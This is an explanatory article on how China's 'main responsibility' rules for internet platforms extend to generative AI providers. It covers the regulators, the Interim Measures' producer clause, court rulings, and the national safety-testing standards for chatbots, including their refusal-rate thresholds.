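# How China's "main responsibility" rule for internet platforms applies to generative AI providers

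## What is "main responsibility", and how does it bind internet companies?

Main responsibility (主体责任, sometimes translated as "primary responsibility") is a principle of Chinese regulation, and of the Chinese Communist Party's internal rules, under which an organisation is held responsible first for what happens in its own domain. For an internet company, that domain is the content on its service, much of which other people wrote. The regulator holds the company accountable for carrying a banned post, though its author may also be punished.

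The main responsibility principle also applies to generative AI providers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued in July 2023, build on duties that regulators developed over more than two decades for websites, search engines and social media.

The Party also uses "main responsibility" for its own committees' duties in "ideological work", its effort to control which political ideas circulate. That system is separate from the one for internet companies. The two share language and some personnel, but they bind different people and carry different penalties.

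### The Central Propaganda Department and the CAC

The Central Propaganda Department is the Party Central Committee's department for ideology, media and culture. Official English texts call it the Publicity Department. It runs some institutions directly, but according to *Engineers of the Human Soul* (Green, Mark and Ho, 2023), most of its work is "guiding" and "coordinating" bodies outside its own hierarchy, including universities, news organisations and nominally private firms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content. It is both a government agency and the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

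The head of the CAC generally also serves as a deputy head of the Department, according to Green and colleagues. Zhuang Rongwen took over the commission's office in August 2018, and Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018) listed deputy head of the Department among Zhuang's other posts. Zhuang still held both posts in 2024. Li Shulei headed the Department as of 2023. In September 2026, Zhang Yongjun replaced Niu Yibing as a deputy director of the CAC in a reshuffle that did not change the director, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

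How far the Department steers the CAC is harder to establish. Wang's *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's media regulators as government departments subject to the Department's directives. But the CAC is not simply the Department's subordinate, because it also answers to a commission led by Xi himself, while another member of the Politburo Standing Committee chairs the Party group that oversees the Department. The CAC alone issued the two texts that did most to define main responsibility for platforms, the Ecosystem Provisions of 2019 and the 2021 Opinions. The Department co-issued separate opinions on algorithms in 2021 but did not sign the Interim Measures. There is no documentation of who drafted which rule, so any claim that the Department shaped the CAC's own rules is an inference from their documented shared leadership and the chain of command.

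### How the Party makes its own committees answerable

The ideological work responsibility system makes particular committees and named officials responsible for a general political duty. The Party established the system in its 2015 implementing measures and confirmed it in the 2019 Regulations on Propaganda Work, the first Party by-laws to give unified guidance on propaganda. According to Green and colleagues, carrying out the system is one of the seven core functions of Party committees at every level. Lower-level committees have written their own versions, and it is easiest to see how the system works in one of these.

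Shanghai University of Engineering Science (2018) issued such a rule to its colleges and departments. Each college's Party committee bears main responsibility for its ideological work. The committee's secretary is the "first responsible person" (第一责任人), who must personally assign important work, look into important problems and handle major incidents. The dean, the college's administrative head, bears an "important responsibility" alongside the secretary, and the other leaders are responsible for ideological work in the areas they manage. Every semester, the committee must hold a discussion dedicated to ideological work and report to the university's Party committee. After an incident, it must submit a written report on the causes, the handling and the lessons.

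These duties extend to textbooks, lectures, student societies, foreign funding and religion. Online, a college must routinely monitor opinion, have a procedure for responding to controversies, steer discussion in a positive direction, and check its websites for security weaknesses. The Party's central rules on online ideology are internal documents, and local texts of this kind are the best public guide to their contents.

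Propaganda departments supervise ideological work from above, both day to day and through special inspections, as Green and colleagues report. The Shanghai rule lists thirteen grounds for holding leaders to account. Some concern conduct, such as concealing a problem or, for the first responsible person, staying away from the front line during a serious incident. Others concern results, so a serious problem in the college's "online ideological security" is itself a ground for discipline, whatever procedures the committee had followed.

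Xi returned to officials' responsibility for the internet at a Politburo study session on 28 November 2025. According to the state news agency's summary, which CSET translated as *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*, departments at all levels should strengthen their "political responsibility and leadership responsibility" for governing the internet. *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published the speech itself in its 1 December 2026 issue, and Jia and Liu translated it in *Xi Jinping on China's internet governance* (2026).

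Xi's *使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地* (2026) sets out a single scheme in which Party committees lead, the government manages, platforms bear the main responsibility (平台主责, a shortened form of the term), society cooperates and internet users take part. To make platforms meet this responsibility, Xi proposed policy guidance, administrative licensing, and economic rewards and penalties. He also repeated an old warning that a Party unable to master the internet will not stay in power for long.

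### From a monitoring duty to a general principle

Internet companies had to police content before the term "main responsibility" came into use. In September 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its first regulation on internet information services. It required every provider to watch for illegal content and immediately stop the distribution of any it found. Providers also had to record users' violations and give information to the authorities on request. Ma and Hu (2025), in *中國民營互聯網企業的「非正式」監管*, a study of how the state regulates private internet firms, point out that by delegating this work, the State Council left companies to pay for it, for instance by hiring content reviewers.

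Unlike internet platforms, newspapers and broadcasters must each have a sponsor unit, such as a Party or government department or a state-owned enterprise, which is ultimately responsible for what the outlet publishes. Wang notes that the large social media platforms, all of them private, have no sponsor and so keep more discretion over moderation. Main responsibility in effect gives the company itself the responsibility a sponsor would have had.

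Wang dates the official emphasis on the term to around 2014, as platforms became the main gateway to news. Xi made the best-known statement at a symposium on cybersecurity and informatisation in April 2016, saying that internet companies should bear the main responsibility for online information, government regulators should strengthen their supervision, and the two should cooperate closely.

Regulators soon extended the idea to individuals. According to China Media Project, the CAC called in more than 60 representatives of state-run websites and commercial portals in August 2016 and told them that a system of "editor-in-chief responsibility" (总编辑责任制) would apply at priority sites. Senior staff would be directly responsible for content that broke the censorship rules, and sites had to monitor content around the clock. The CAC was reacting to several portals that had embarrassed Xi that year.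 Fox News (2016) reported that Tencent had fired its top editor over a July headline that said Xi had delivered a "furious" speech instead of an "important" one.

According to Wang, every relevant regulation on platform responsibility from 2017 onward included the principle. The CAC's rules on public accounts and group chats, issued in September 2017, are an early example. In the announcement, reprinted as *网信办发两规* (2017), the agency blamed the spread of pornography, rumours and fraud partly on providers that had neglected their main responsibility for management. In practice, the duty applies mostly to what ordinary users post. Executives Wang interviewed between 2017 and 2022 confirmed that platforms generally do not moderate accounts run by the government or media organisations, although keyword filters still apply to those accounts.

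The CAC issued the Ecosystem Provisions in December 2019, gathering these duties into a general code that took effect in March 2020. Hebei University of Technology's *网络文明专题学习参考资料汇编* (2022), a study reader from the university's Party propaganda department, reprints both the Provisions and the 2021 Opinions. The Provisions set out three roles. A content producer is any organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes online content. A platform provides the service that distributes it. A user is anyone who uses such a service, and one person can be both user and producer. The Provisions also divide content into three classes, and the duties vary with the class.

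| Class of content | Examples | Producer's duty | Platform's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned (eleven categories) | Subverting state power; harming the nation's honour; rumours that disturb social order; obscenity | Must not make, copy or publish it | Must not spread it; on finding it, must act at once, keep records and report |
| Harmful (nine categories) | Sensational headlines; celebrity scandal; "improper" comment on disasters; vulgarity | Must take measures to prevent and resist it | Must guard against spreading it and keep it out of prominent positions; same duties on finding it |
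| Encouraged (seven categories) | Xi Jinping Thought; Party policy; core socialist values; China's economic and social achievements | Encouraged to make it | Encouraged to display it prominently |

Article 8 requires platforms to fulfil their main responsibility for managing content. The articles after it require each platform to have procedures for user registration, review before publication, review of comments, real-time patrols and emergencies. The platform must also name a person in charge of content governance, employ specialists suited to the size of its business, and compile an annual report.

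The "prominent positions" in the table include home pages, pop-up windows, trending lists and default search results. Recommendation algorithms must follow the same priorities, while leaving room for human intervention and user choice. The code therefore governs which content is displayed prominently as well as which content is banned. It also addresses AI briefly, in an article that forbids producers, platforms and users from using deep learning or other new technologies for anything the law prohibits.

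### What the 2021 Opinions added

In September 2021 the CAC published its opinions on tightening website platforms' main responsibility for managing content. The verb translated as "tightening", 压实, literally means to press something down until it is firm. The CAC said that platforms misunderstood their role and had incomplete procedures, so banned content kept coming back. The document sets ten tasks, which Chinascope's *China Stepped up Control of Web Contents* (2021) summarises in English. Unlike the Provisions, it lists no penalties, and its force comes from giving local regulators detailed requirements to check.

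The first task contains the most far-reaching phrase, which makes platforms "responsible for the results of how content is presented" (对信息内容呈现结果负责). Platforms can't meet this duty just by monitoring and removing content, because it covers whatever the user ends up seeing, including rankings and search results in which each item is lawful on its own.

The editor-in-chief system began with news portals and now covers all of a platform's products and every stage of review. No editor can read everything that millions of users post, so much of the rest of the task concerns reviewing content at that scale. Companies must have human reviewers check a wider range of content and give them more detailed standards. They must also keep an up-to-date library of illegal content samples to improve automatic filtering. They must check content that touches on national security, people's livelihoods or the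 public interest more often and at several points in the process.

Under a separate task, platforms must match their staffing to the scale of their business and increase both the number of content reviewers and their share of the workforce. The CAC set no ratio, but it required controls on hiring, appraisal and departure, and a blacklist of offending employees.

Other provisions cover product design and business strategy. Platforms should subscribe to more material from mainstream media, file their recommendation algorithms with the authorities as required, and record every human intervention in how information spreads. Any new technology with "media attributes" and the capacity to mobilise opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. The CAC wrote that provision more than a year before chatbots became a mass product, but they clearly fit its description.

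The closing part requires companies to treat main responsibility as a "CEO project" (CEO工程), put it on top management's agenda, and draw up a timetable and a task list. They must report to the local CAC office every year on how they have fulfilled it, and report major matters promptly. The local office bears "territorial" responsibility for the companies in its area. It must keep a ledger on each platform's performance, hold regular meetings to circulate typical cases, and inspect whether the required procedures exist and work.

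### Is it one system or two?

The 2021 Opinions resemble the Shanghai university's rule. Both use the term "main responsibility", and the CAC calls platforms the "first responsible person" for content, the title the Party gives to a committee's secretary. Both involve the person at the top in the work, require regular reports to higher authorities, and provide for inspection by them. Under both, a bad result can count as a failure even if procedures were in place.

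The resemblance is strong evidence of a common administrative style, but weaker evidence that the CAC copied the Party's system. Neither the Provisions nor the Opinions cite the ideological work rules as their basis. The Provisions are based on the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the regulation of 2000. The Opinions do invoke the principle that the Party controls the internet, and they require political standards to apply at every stage of managing it. But a private company's chief executive may not be a Party member, and the CAC acts against the company under administrative law, whereas a Party committee's leaders face discipline from their own superiors.

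The two systems overlap in the role of the official who runs a city's CAC office. That official is responsible for the platforms registered there and, as a Party cadre, also has the kind of political responsibility for the internet that Xi stressed in 2025. A scandal on a local platform can therefore count against the official. We can reasonably infer that this makes officials press companies harder than the regulations alone would, though the texts show only that the incentive exists, not how strong it is.

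Party rules also apply directly to private firms, though less strictly than to state-owned enterprises. Pei explains in *Ideological Indoctrination under Xi Jinping* that the 2019 propaganda regulations require state-owned enterprises to set up propaganda departments in their Party organisations, while private firms must appoint propaganda personnel only "depending on the circumstances".

Ma and Hu studied a second channel, the building of Party branches inside private internet companies, using the experience of China's top 100 internet firms in 2020. They call this "informal" regulation. In formal regulation, as they define it, a state body applies binding rules and punishes breaches, and main responsibility is clearly of this kind. A Party branch can instead monitor the firm's activities, influence decisions, recommend Party members for key posts, and draw successful entrepreneurs into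 the Party. Ma and Hu conclude that this gives the government flexibility where formal rules do not reach.

They also found that most companies were calculating about it, taking an active part when it was useful or necessary to them. Firms that did not need political protection, typically those earning mainly from overseas markets, showed little enthusiasm. This is evidence against the idea that Party branches run the platforms from within. For most firms, the binding pressure probably comes from the regulator.

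Researchers disagree about what kind of legal liability this amounts to. A 2015 UNESCO study by Rebecca MacKinnon and co-authors classed China's approach as "strict liability", in contrast to the broad immunity of American platforms and the conditional liability of the European Union, where platforms are protected if they remove illegal content once they know of it. Wang considers the label misleading because it merges a platform's relationship with the regulator and its relationship with users. A platform may be strictly liable to the regulator for hosting some kinds of banned content, especially politically sensitive material, but its liability to a user whose rights a post has infringed is conditional, much as in Europe.

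The legal texts support Wang's distinction, though "strict" needs some qualification even on the regulator's side. Under the Ecosystem Provisions, a company that lacks required procedures or hasn't filed its annual report first faces a summons to a meeting, a warning and a deadline. It faces a suspension of updates only if it refuses to comply or the case is serious. The rule is harsher for banned content. A platform that acts promptly on a defamed user's notice owes that user no damages under the Civil Code, but it may still be answerable to the CAC, because Article 10 of the Provisions forbids platforms to spread banned content at all.

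## Why are generative AI providers treated as producers of content?

A social media company's main responsibility covers text that its users wrote. With a chatbot, the user supplies only a question, and the company's model generates the answer. Between September 2021 and July 2023, Chinese regulators settled who is responsible for that answer by extending existing categories.

### From recommendation to generation

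On 17 September 2021, nine bodies issued guiding opinions on the algorithms that internet services use. The CAC signed first and the Central Propaganda Department second. The other signatories were the market and broadcasting regulators and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, public security, and culture and tourism. These algorithm opinions are separate from the 2021 Opinions on platforms.

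Under the algorithm opinions, companies should bear main responsibility for the results of applying their algorithms ("对算法应用产生的结果负主体责任"). DigiChina's English version, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), uses "primary responsibility" for 主体责任. Under this wording, a company can't excuse a bad result by saying that software chose it.

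The Department was one of the nine bodies that issued the opinions. They addressed the opinions to provincial Party propaganda departments, among others, and listed propaganda authorities among those that should supervise algorithms alongside the CAC. They also wanted assessors to study the "ideological" risks of algorithms. But the opinions are policy guidance and carry no penalties, and the Department did not sign any of the three binding rules that followed.

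The first of these was a set of rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022. The CAC drafted them alone, but the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator joined it in signing the final version, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 7 requires companies to "落实算法安全主体责任", or fulfil their main responsibility for algorithm security, through procedures such as algorithm review, ethics review and emergency response. Despite their name, the rules also cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content, the first of five types listed in Article 2.

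"Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the regulators' term for using such algorithms to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. It covers both deepfakes and ordinary question-and-answer dialogue. The CAC and the ministries of industry and public security issued rules on it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 7 requires service providers to "carry out main responsibility for information security" (落实信息安全主体责任), and Article 10 requires them to review both what users enter and what the system produces.

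The deep synthesis rules still treat the user as the content producer. They define a user as anyone who uses the service to make, copy, publish or spread information, which closely follows the definition of a content producer in the Ecosystem Provisions. The company providing the service must check the output, but the rules do not treat the company as the producer.

### What Article 9 changed

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures for comment on 11 April 2023. Under Article 5, providers bore responsibility "as the producer of the content generated by the product" ("承担该产品生成内容生产者的责任"), as translated in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). In the final text the clause moved to Article 9, under which providers "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content in accordance with law" ("依法承担网络信息内容生产者责任"),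 as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

The draft described the provider as a producer in ordinary language, while the final text uses the defined term from the Ecosystem Provisions, so a provider takes on the duties already attached to that term. The final text also adds "in accordance with law" (依法), so the extent of the responsibility depends on other legislation, whereas the draft could have been read as making providers responsible for anything wrong with any output.

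Seven agencies, led by the CAC, issued the final text on 10 July 2023. The others were the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency), the National Radio and Television Administration, and the four ministries responsible for education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security.

A chatbot company's "main responsibility" (主体责任) comes from related rules, not the Interim Measures, which never use the phrase. A public chatbot is normally also a deep synthesis service, so its operator has main responsibility for information security. The recommendation rules add main responsibility for algorithm security where a service falls within their scope, which includes generative algorithms. If the company also runs a service where people publish what the model generates, the Ecosystem Provisions give it a platform's main responsibility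 for managing content. Article 9 of the Interim Measures separately makes the company responsible for the output as its own content.

The agencies did not explain this choice in the official questions and answers on the Measures. That document mentions neither main responsibility nor the producer clause. A plausible reason is that the provider has more control over the output than the user does. The provider selects the training data, tunes the model and can filter its answers, while a user who asks an innocent question can't foresee the answer.

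The questions and answers present the Measures as carrying out Xi's instructions and the decisions of the Party's Central Committee. This is evidence of the leadership's influence, but not of the Department's.

A year later, the CPC Central Committee adopted a broad reform programme at its Third Plenum, published in English as *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024). According to Interconnected's *Third Plenum on Generative AI*, the term "generative artificial intelligence" appears only once in the decision. It is in the section on cultural reform, under item 40, which covers cyberspace governance and includes a commitment to combine the development and management of online content.

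The placement shows that the leadership grouped the management of generative AI with online content and culture, which fits the producer label. It does not show that the Department took charge of AI, and because the decision dates from July 2024, it can't explain a rule from July 2023. The Party also treated AI as more than a cultural matter. The decision mentions AI in passages on technology and economic growth, and Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenums Resolution on Reforms* (2024) lists a separate promise to set up a system to supervise AI security.

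### One banned sentence in two places

Both the Ecosystem Provisions and the Interim Measures ban content that incites people to subvert state power. If someone posts such content on a social network, that person is the producer and the network is the platform. Article 34 of the Ecosystem Provisions then requires the network to act against the producer, with measures that range from a warning to closing the account.

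If a chatbot generates the same sentence in reply to a harmless question, the provider is the producer. Article 6 of the Provisions forbids producers to *make* banned content as well as to publish it. Under a literal reading, the provider breaks this rule as soon as the model generates the sentence, even if only one person sees it. The provider also can't apply the sanction in Article 34 to itself by closing its own account, so the regulator has to deal with the company directly.

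| Situation | Producer | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person posts the sentence on a social network | The person | The network | The person |
| A chatbot generates it in a private conversation | The provider | No separate platform | The person who asked |
| That person copies it to a social network | The provider, for generating it; the person, for publishing it | The network | The person |
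| The chatbot company shows it in a public feed of generated content | The provider | The same provider | Those who use the feed |

The last row is the clearest example of a provider with two roles, generating the content and running the service that distributes it. A provider with no public feed still has some of a platform's duties, because the Measures require it to act against users who use the service to break the law.

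Responsibility is harder to divide when a user deliberately asks for banned content, because the user has also broken the Measures. Article 9 still makes no exception for output that a user provoked. The definition of a provider also includes anyone who offers a generative service through a programming interface, which lets other companies build the model into their own apps. The model's developer and the app's operator may therefore both be providers of the same answer, and the Measures contain no rule for dividing responsibility between them.

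### What changed between the draft and the final text

A marked-up comparison of the two versions by Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese law firm, shows that the agencies changed the rules on scope, accuracy and users' duties as well as the producer clause.

The draft covered the research, development and use of generative AI products. AGORA's English version suggests that research was covered in its own right, but the Chinese can also mean research and development for a service offered to the public. The final text resolves this ambiguity by applying only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It expressly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The Measures, including Article 9, therefore do not apply to a bank that gives a chatbot only to its own staff. If a foreign service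 reaches users in mainland China and breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it.

The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". No provider of a large language model could have guaranteed that, since these models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next and sometimes produce fluent falsehoods. Article 4 of the final text instead requires providers to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The agencies made a similar change for training data. Providers must now work to improve its truth and accuracy but no longer have to ensure them. The final text still bans "false and harmful information", but only where laws and administrative regulations prohibit it.

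The final Measures give users a more explicit share of responsibility than the draft did. The draft's content rules applied to those who provide generative AI. It mostly dealt with users through the provider, which had to guide them towards proper use and cut off those who misbehaved. The final Article 4 applies to "the provision and use" of these services, so users must also obey the content rules. Providers must sign an agreement with registered users that sets out both sides' rights and obligations. Responsibility still falls heavily on providers, because the article on breaches of the Measures targets them.

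### Producer, platform or a new kind of intermediary?

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether generative AI providers are really producers of content. The answer matters most in private lawsuits. *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Yang Dong, Li Mingxuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that supplies content generally has a duty to review it, and that the law tends to presume the company is at fault if the content causes damage. A company that supplies only a technical service is generally liable only if it knew or should have known of the problem and failed to act.

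Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, a study of copyright liability, argues that a provider is still a network service provider, the category that includes search engines and hosting services. Xiong points out that the Measures contradict themselves by defining the company as a provider of *services* in Article 22 and giving it the responsibility of a *content* producer in Article 9. Xiong's positive case rests on how generation works:

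- The company does not store the disputed picture in advance or offer it to the public.
- It can't determine what a given prompt will produce, and the same prompt may produce different results.
- It delivers the picture to one user, who then decides whether to publish it.

Xiong therefore wants courts to apply the "safe harbour" rule, which protects an intermediary that takes the necessary measures once it knows of an infringement. If a particular prompt reliably reproduced a protected work, those measures could include changing the model's parameters. A provider that steered users towards infringing prompts would lose the protection.

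The comparison with a search engine works well when a user asks for a famous cartoon character by name, but less well when the model answers an innocent question with a false statement. A search engine points to a page that someone else wrote, but the false statement did not exist until the provider's model generated it.

Yang Xianbin (2024), in *The Assumption and Limitation of Indirect Infringement Liability*, accepts that providers are content producers but also treats them as platform managers. On this view, a provider has a duty to review content. If it fails to do so, it normally pays only a supplementary share of the damages, which it can try to recover from others. It becomes jointly liable if it knew or should have known of the infringement.

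Yang Dong and colleagues would go further and create a separate legal category, because a provider falls between a technical service and a supplier of content. They would divide this category by what each company can control. A company that trained its own model would owe more care over training data than one renting another company's model, and a company that serves the public directly would have to supervise users more closely than one selling access to app developers. This would solve a problem with Article 9, which gives all of these companies the same label. But regulators and courts would have to establish who controlled what in each case, often with evidence that only the companies hold. To address this, Yang and colleagues would let courts presume fault when a provider refuses to hand over records.

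Other scholars would place more responsibility on users. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that the risks in using a model depend mainly on the user, who writes the prompt and chooses what to do with the result. They would generally require users to label and check generated content, with heavier duties for professionals whose use carries high risk.

### How civil courts have ruled

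Courts reached similar outcomes by different reasoning in two copyright cases over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In one, the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI platform liable after it generated pictures substantially similar to the character. According to Xiong, the court found that the platform lacked a proper complaints channel, a risk warning and a conspicuous label, all of which it thought the Interim Measures required. The platform had also failed to take technical steps to prevent the similar pictures. In Xiong's reading, the court in effect treated the platform as a content supplier that had directly infringed copyright.

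In the Hangzhou case, users could upload Ultraman pictures to train models that generated lookalikes, according to Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had no automatic duty to review users' prompts or their use of the output in advance. It could be liable for helping users infringe only if it was at fault. The court found it at fault and therefore liable, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. The appeal court wanted fault to depend on factors such as the state of the technology, the cost of safer designs and the effect of liability on the industry, so that the duty of care stays "at a reasonable level".

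The Hangzhou Internet Court then had to decide whether a provider is liable for an ordinary mistake. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that in 2025 a man asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot kept generating text that affirmed the error. It also generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong, and text suggesting that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan.

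The court dismissed the whole claim. It ruled that the promise did not bind the company, because the AI system is not a legal person, was not acting as the company's agent, and could not give the man reasonable grounds to rely on its output. The court also refused to apply strict product liability, under which a producer can be liable without fault. It classified the chatbot as a service and applied the Civil Code's general rule that liability requires fault.

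The court then considered what duty of care the provider owed. Providers have a stricter duty to review toxic, harmful or illegal content. For ordinary inaccuracies, the court relied on the wording of Article 4 and held that a provider must take measures to improve accuracy but need not guarantee it. The draft's "true and accurate" wording would have made this reasoning much harder. The court found no fault because the company had displayed clear notices that answers might be wrong and had used the industry's usual technical safeguards. It also found that the man had not shown any actual loss.

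Liang dates the ruling to January 2026, but the court had announced on 29 December 2025 that it was already in effect, since neither side had appealed. The ruling is a single first-instance decision about a harmless error. The court indicated that services involving medicine, psychological counselling or emotional companionship would have to meet higher standards.

The ruling is compatible with Article 9 because a provider's liability to the regulator, like a platform's, is separate from its liability to private claimants. The producer label identifies whom regulators should hold responsible when a model generates content the state has banned, and a wrong campus address is not in any banned category. A private claimant must rely on civil law, which normally requires fault, harm and a causal link between them. Article 40 of the Ecosystem Provisions keeps the same division by leaving compensation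 for harm to be settled "in accordance with law".

In civil cases, courts can still treat compliance with regulatory duties as evidence of whether a company took enough care. The Guangzhou court counted the Ultraman platform's missing safeguards against it, while the Hangzhou court counted the chatbot provider's completed filing and security assessment in its favour.

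## What must a provider do about reviewers, testing and illegal output?

The Interim Measures require many public services to complete the kind of filing and security assessment that helped the chatbot company in the Hangzhou case, but they contain no test questions, pass marks or staffing levels. Those come from two technical texts. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its successor is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

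The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by missing one of its thresholds. But a company that wants to file a public chatbot has strong reasons to comply, because TC260-003 requires an assessment report as part of the filing and the 2025 standard lists support for filing among its purposes. The listed drafters of the 2025 standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and state research bodies, but not the Central Propaganda Department.

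### Training data and the people who annotate it

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use training data and foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt for their own services) from lawful sources. Providers must also respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The article does not specify how much harmful material a dataset may contain.

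The 2025 standard requires a provider to sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider can't use the source. The phrase comes from the banned and harmful classes in the Ecosystem Provisions. The provider must then filter all remaining data before training.

Assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data (text, images, audio and video) by hand, and 96% must be clean. They also check at least 10% of the data automatically, and 98% of that sample must be clean. Providers may use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. TC260-003 barred them from training on information that China blocks online, but the 2025 standard omits this clause.

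Article 8 covers data annotation, in which people or software add information to training data, for instance by marking an answer as unsafe. Providers must write clear annotation rules, check samples of the work, and train and supervise the annotators. Under the 2025 standard, annotators must also pass an assessment before they start, and nobody may review their own work. A reviewer must approve every item of safety data. For other annotation, the provider checks a sample from each batch and discards the whole batch if it finds illegal or unhealthy content.

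### How the tests work

Article 4 bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or harms the country's image. It also bans separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information that the law prohibits. The April 2023 draft would also have banned content that "may upset economic order or social order" (AGORA's translation), a much vaguer category that the final text leaves out. Article 4 also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property and personal rights.

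Both technical texts list 31 risks based on these principles. Eight concern "socialist core values" and cover most of the political bans. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks.

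To test for them, a provider needs a keyword list and three banks of questions:

| Test material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each core-values risk; 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| General question bank | 2,000 questions | 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk; 20 for each other risk | Monthly |
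| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | Monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each topic, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health | Monthly |

The quotas for individual risks cover only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the provider decides how to allocate the other 7,500.

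Suppose a company tests a new chatbot using the smallest permitted samples under the 2025 standard:

- **Acceptable answers:** Assessors put 1,000 questions from the general bank to the model and judge the answers by hand. The pass mark is 90%, so at least 900 must be acceptable. The model must reach the same mark on a sample of 1,000 that software checks.
- **Required refusals:** Assessors ask 300 questions that the model should refuse. The minimum refusal rate is 95%, so it must refuse at least 285 and may answer no more than 15.
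- **Needless refusals:** Assessors ask 300 questions that the model should not refuse. The maximum refusal rate is 5%, so it may refuse no more than 15.

The 90% requirement is in the main text of the 2025 standard. The refusal rates and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix of reference methods, which gives them less formal weight.

The limit on needless refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses almost everything, which would otherwise work because a refusal contains no banned content. It also stops a provider from avoiding politics altogether. If a user asks how the National People's Congress is elected, the model must give an acceptable answer. The provider of a specialised model may leave out topics the model does not cover, but must then add those topics to the questions the model refuses.

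Article 4 allows no quota of banned answers, so a 90% pass mark does not make the other 10% lawful. A 10% failure rate in the test also does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations would produce a banned answer, because the questions target known risks and the standard defines model-generated content as the model's raw output, before filtering or other processing. A live service can block an answer that failed the test.

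The sample of 1,000 is large enough to catch most models that fall clearly short. If a model's true rate of acceptable answers were 88%, it would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 900, assuming the answers are independent. A more serious weakness is that the provider builds its own question bank and can meet every quota with easy questions. The result would then show little about how the model responds to a determined user.

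### Assessment and filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", the regulators' term for services that could shape opinion or prompt collective action. The draft would have required every provider to submit an assessment to the CAC before offering a generative product to the public. The final article covers fewer services and leaves the timing to other rules.

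Under TC260-003, a company can assess itself or hire a third party. It must record a result for each provision and supply evidence. If it fails a provision, it has to explain why, and it may show that a different measure achieves the same effect. The overall conclusion can therefore be that the service "partially" meets the requirements.

TC260-003 required at least three responsible people to sign a self-assessment report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. One person could sign in two of these roles. The signatures linked named people to the company's claims, much as the editor-in-chief system does for platforms. TC260-003 also required companies that build on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. The 2025 standard does not repeat the signature rule or the foundation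 model rule.

### What happens when illegal output appears

Once the service is running, the provider must sign the user agreement that Article 9 requires and tell the public which users and purposes the service suits. Article 15 requires the provider to offer a convenient way to complain, publish its procedure and response time, handle complaints promptly and tell people the outcome. Neither the Measures nor the technical texts specify how many days a response may take.

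A complaint is one way in which a company can learn that its model has generated something illegal. Article 14 then requires a sequence of actions. If a chatbot answered a history question with a passage inciting separatism, the provider's response could look like this:

1. **Stop generation.** The provider interrupts the answer or blocks the prompts that lead to it.
2. **Stop transmission.** It prevents text that the model has already generated from reaching more people, for example by disabling a shared link.
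3. **Remove the content.** It deletes the passage from the conversation and from any public feed it controls.
4. **Correct the model.** It uses further training or other measures to make the model less likely to generate such a passage again.
5. **Report to the authorities.** It informs the relevant regulator.

The first three steps are examples of quick action, and the provider can use other measures. The fourth deals with the cause. Blocking a prompt doesn't change the model, so another user may get the same passage by wording the request differently. The 2025 standard suggests targeted fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. It also requires a new safety assessment after any major update.

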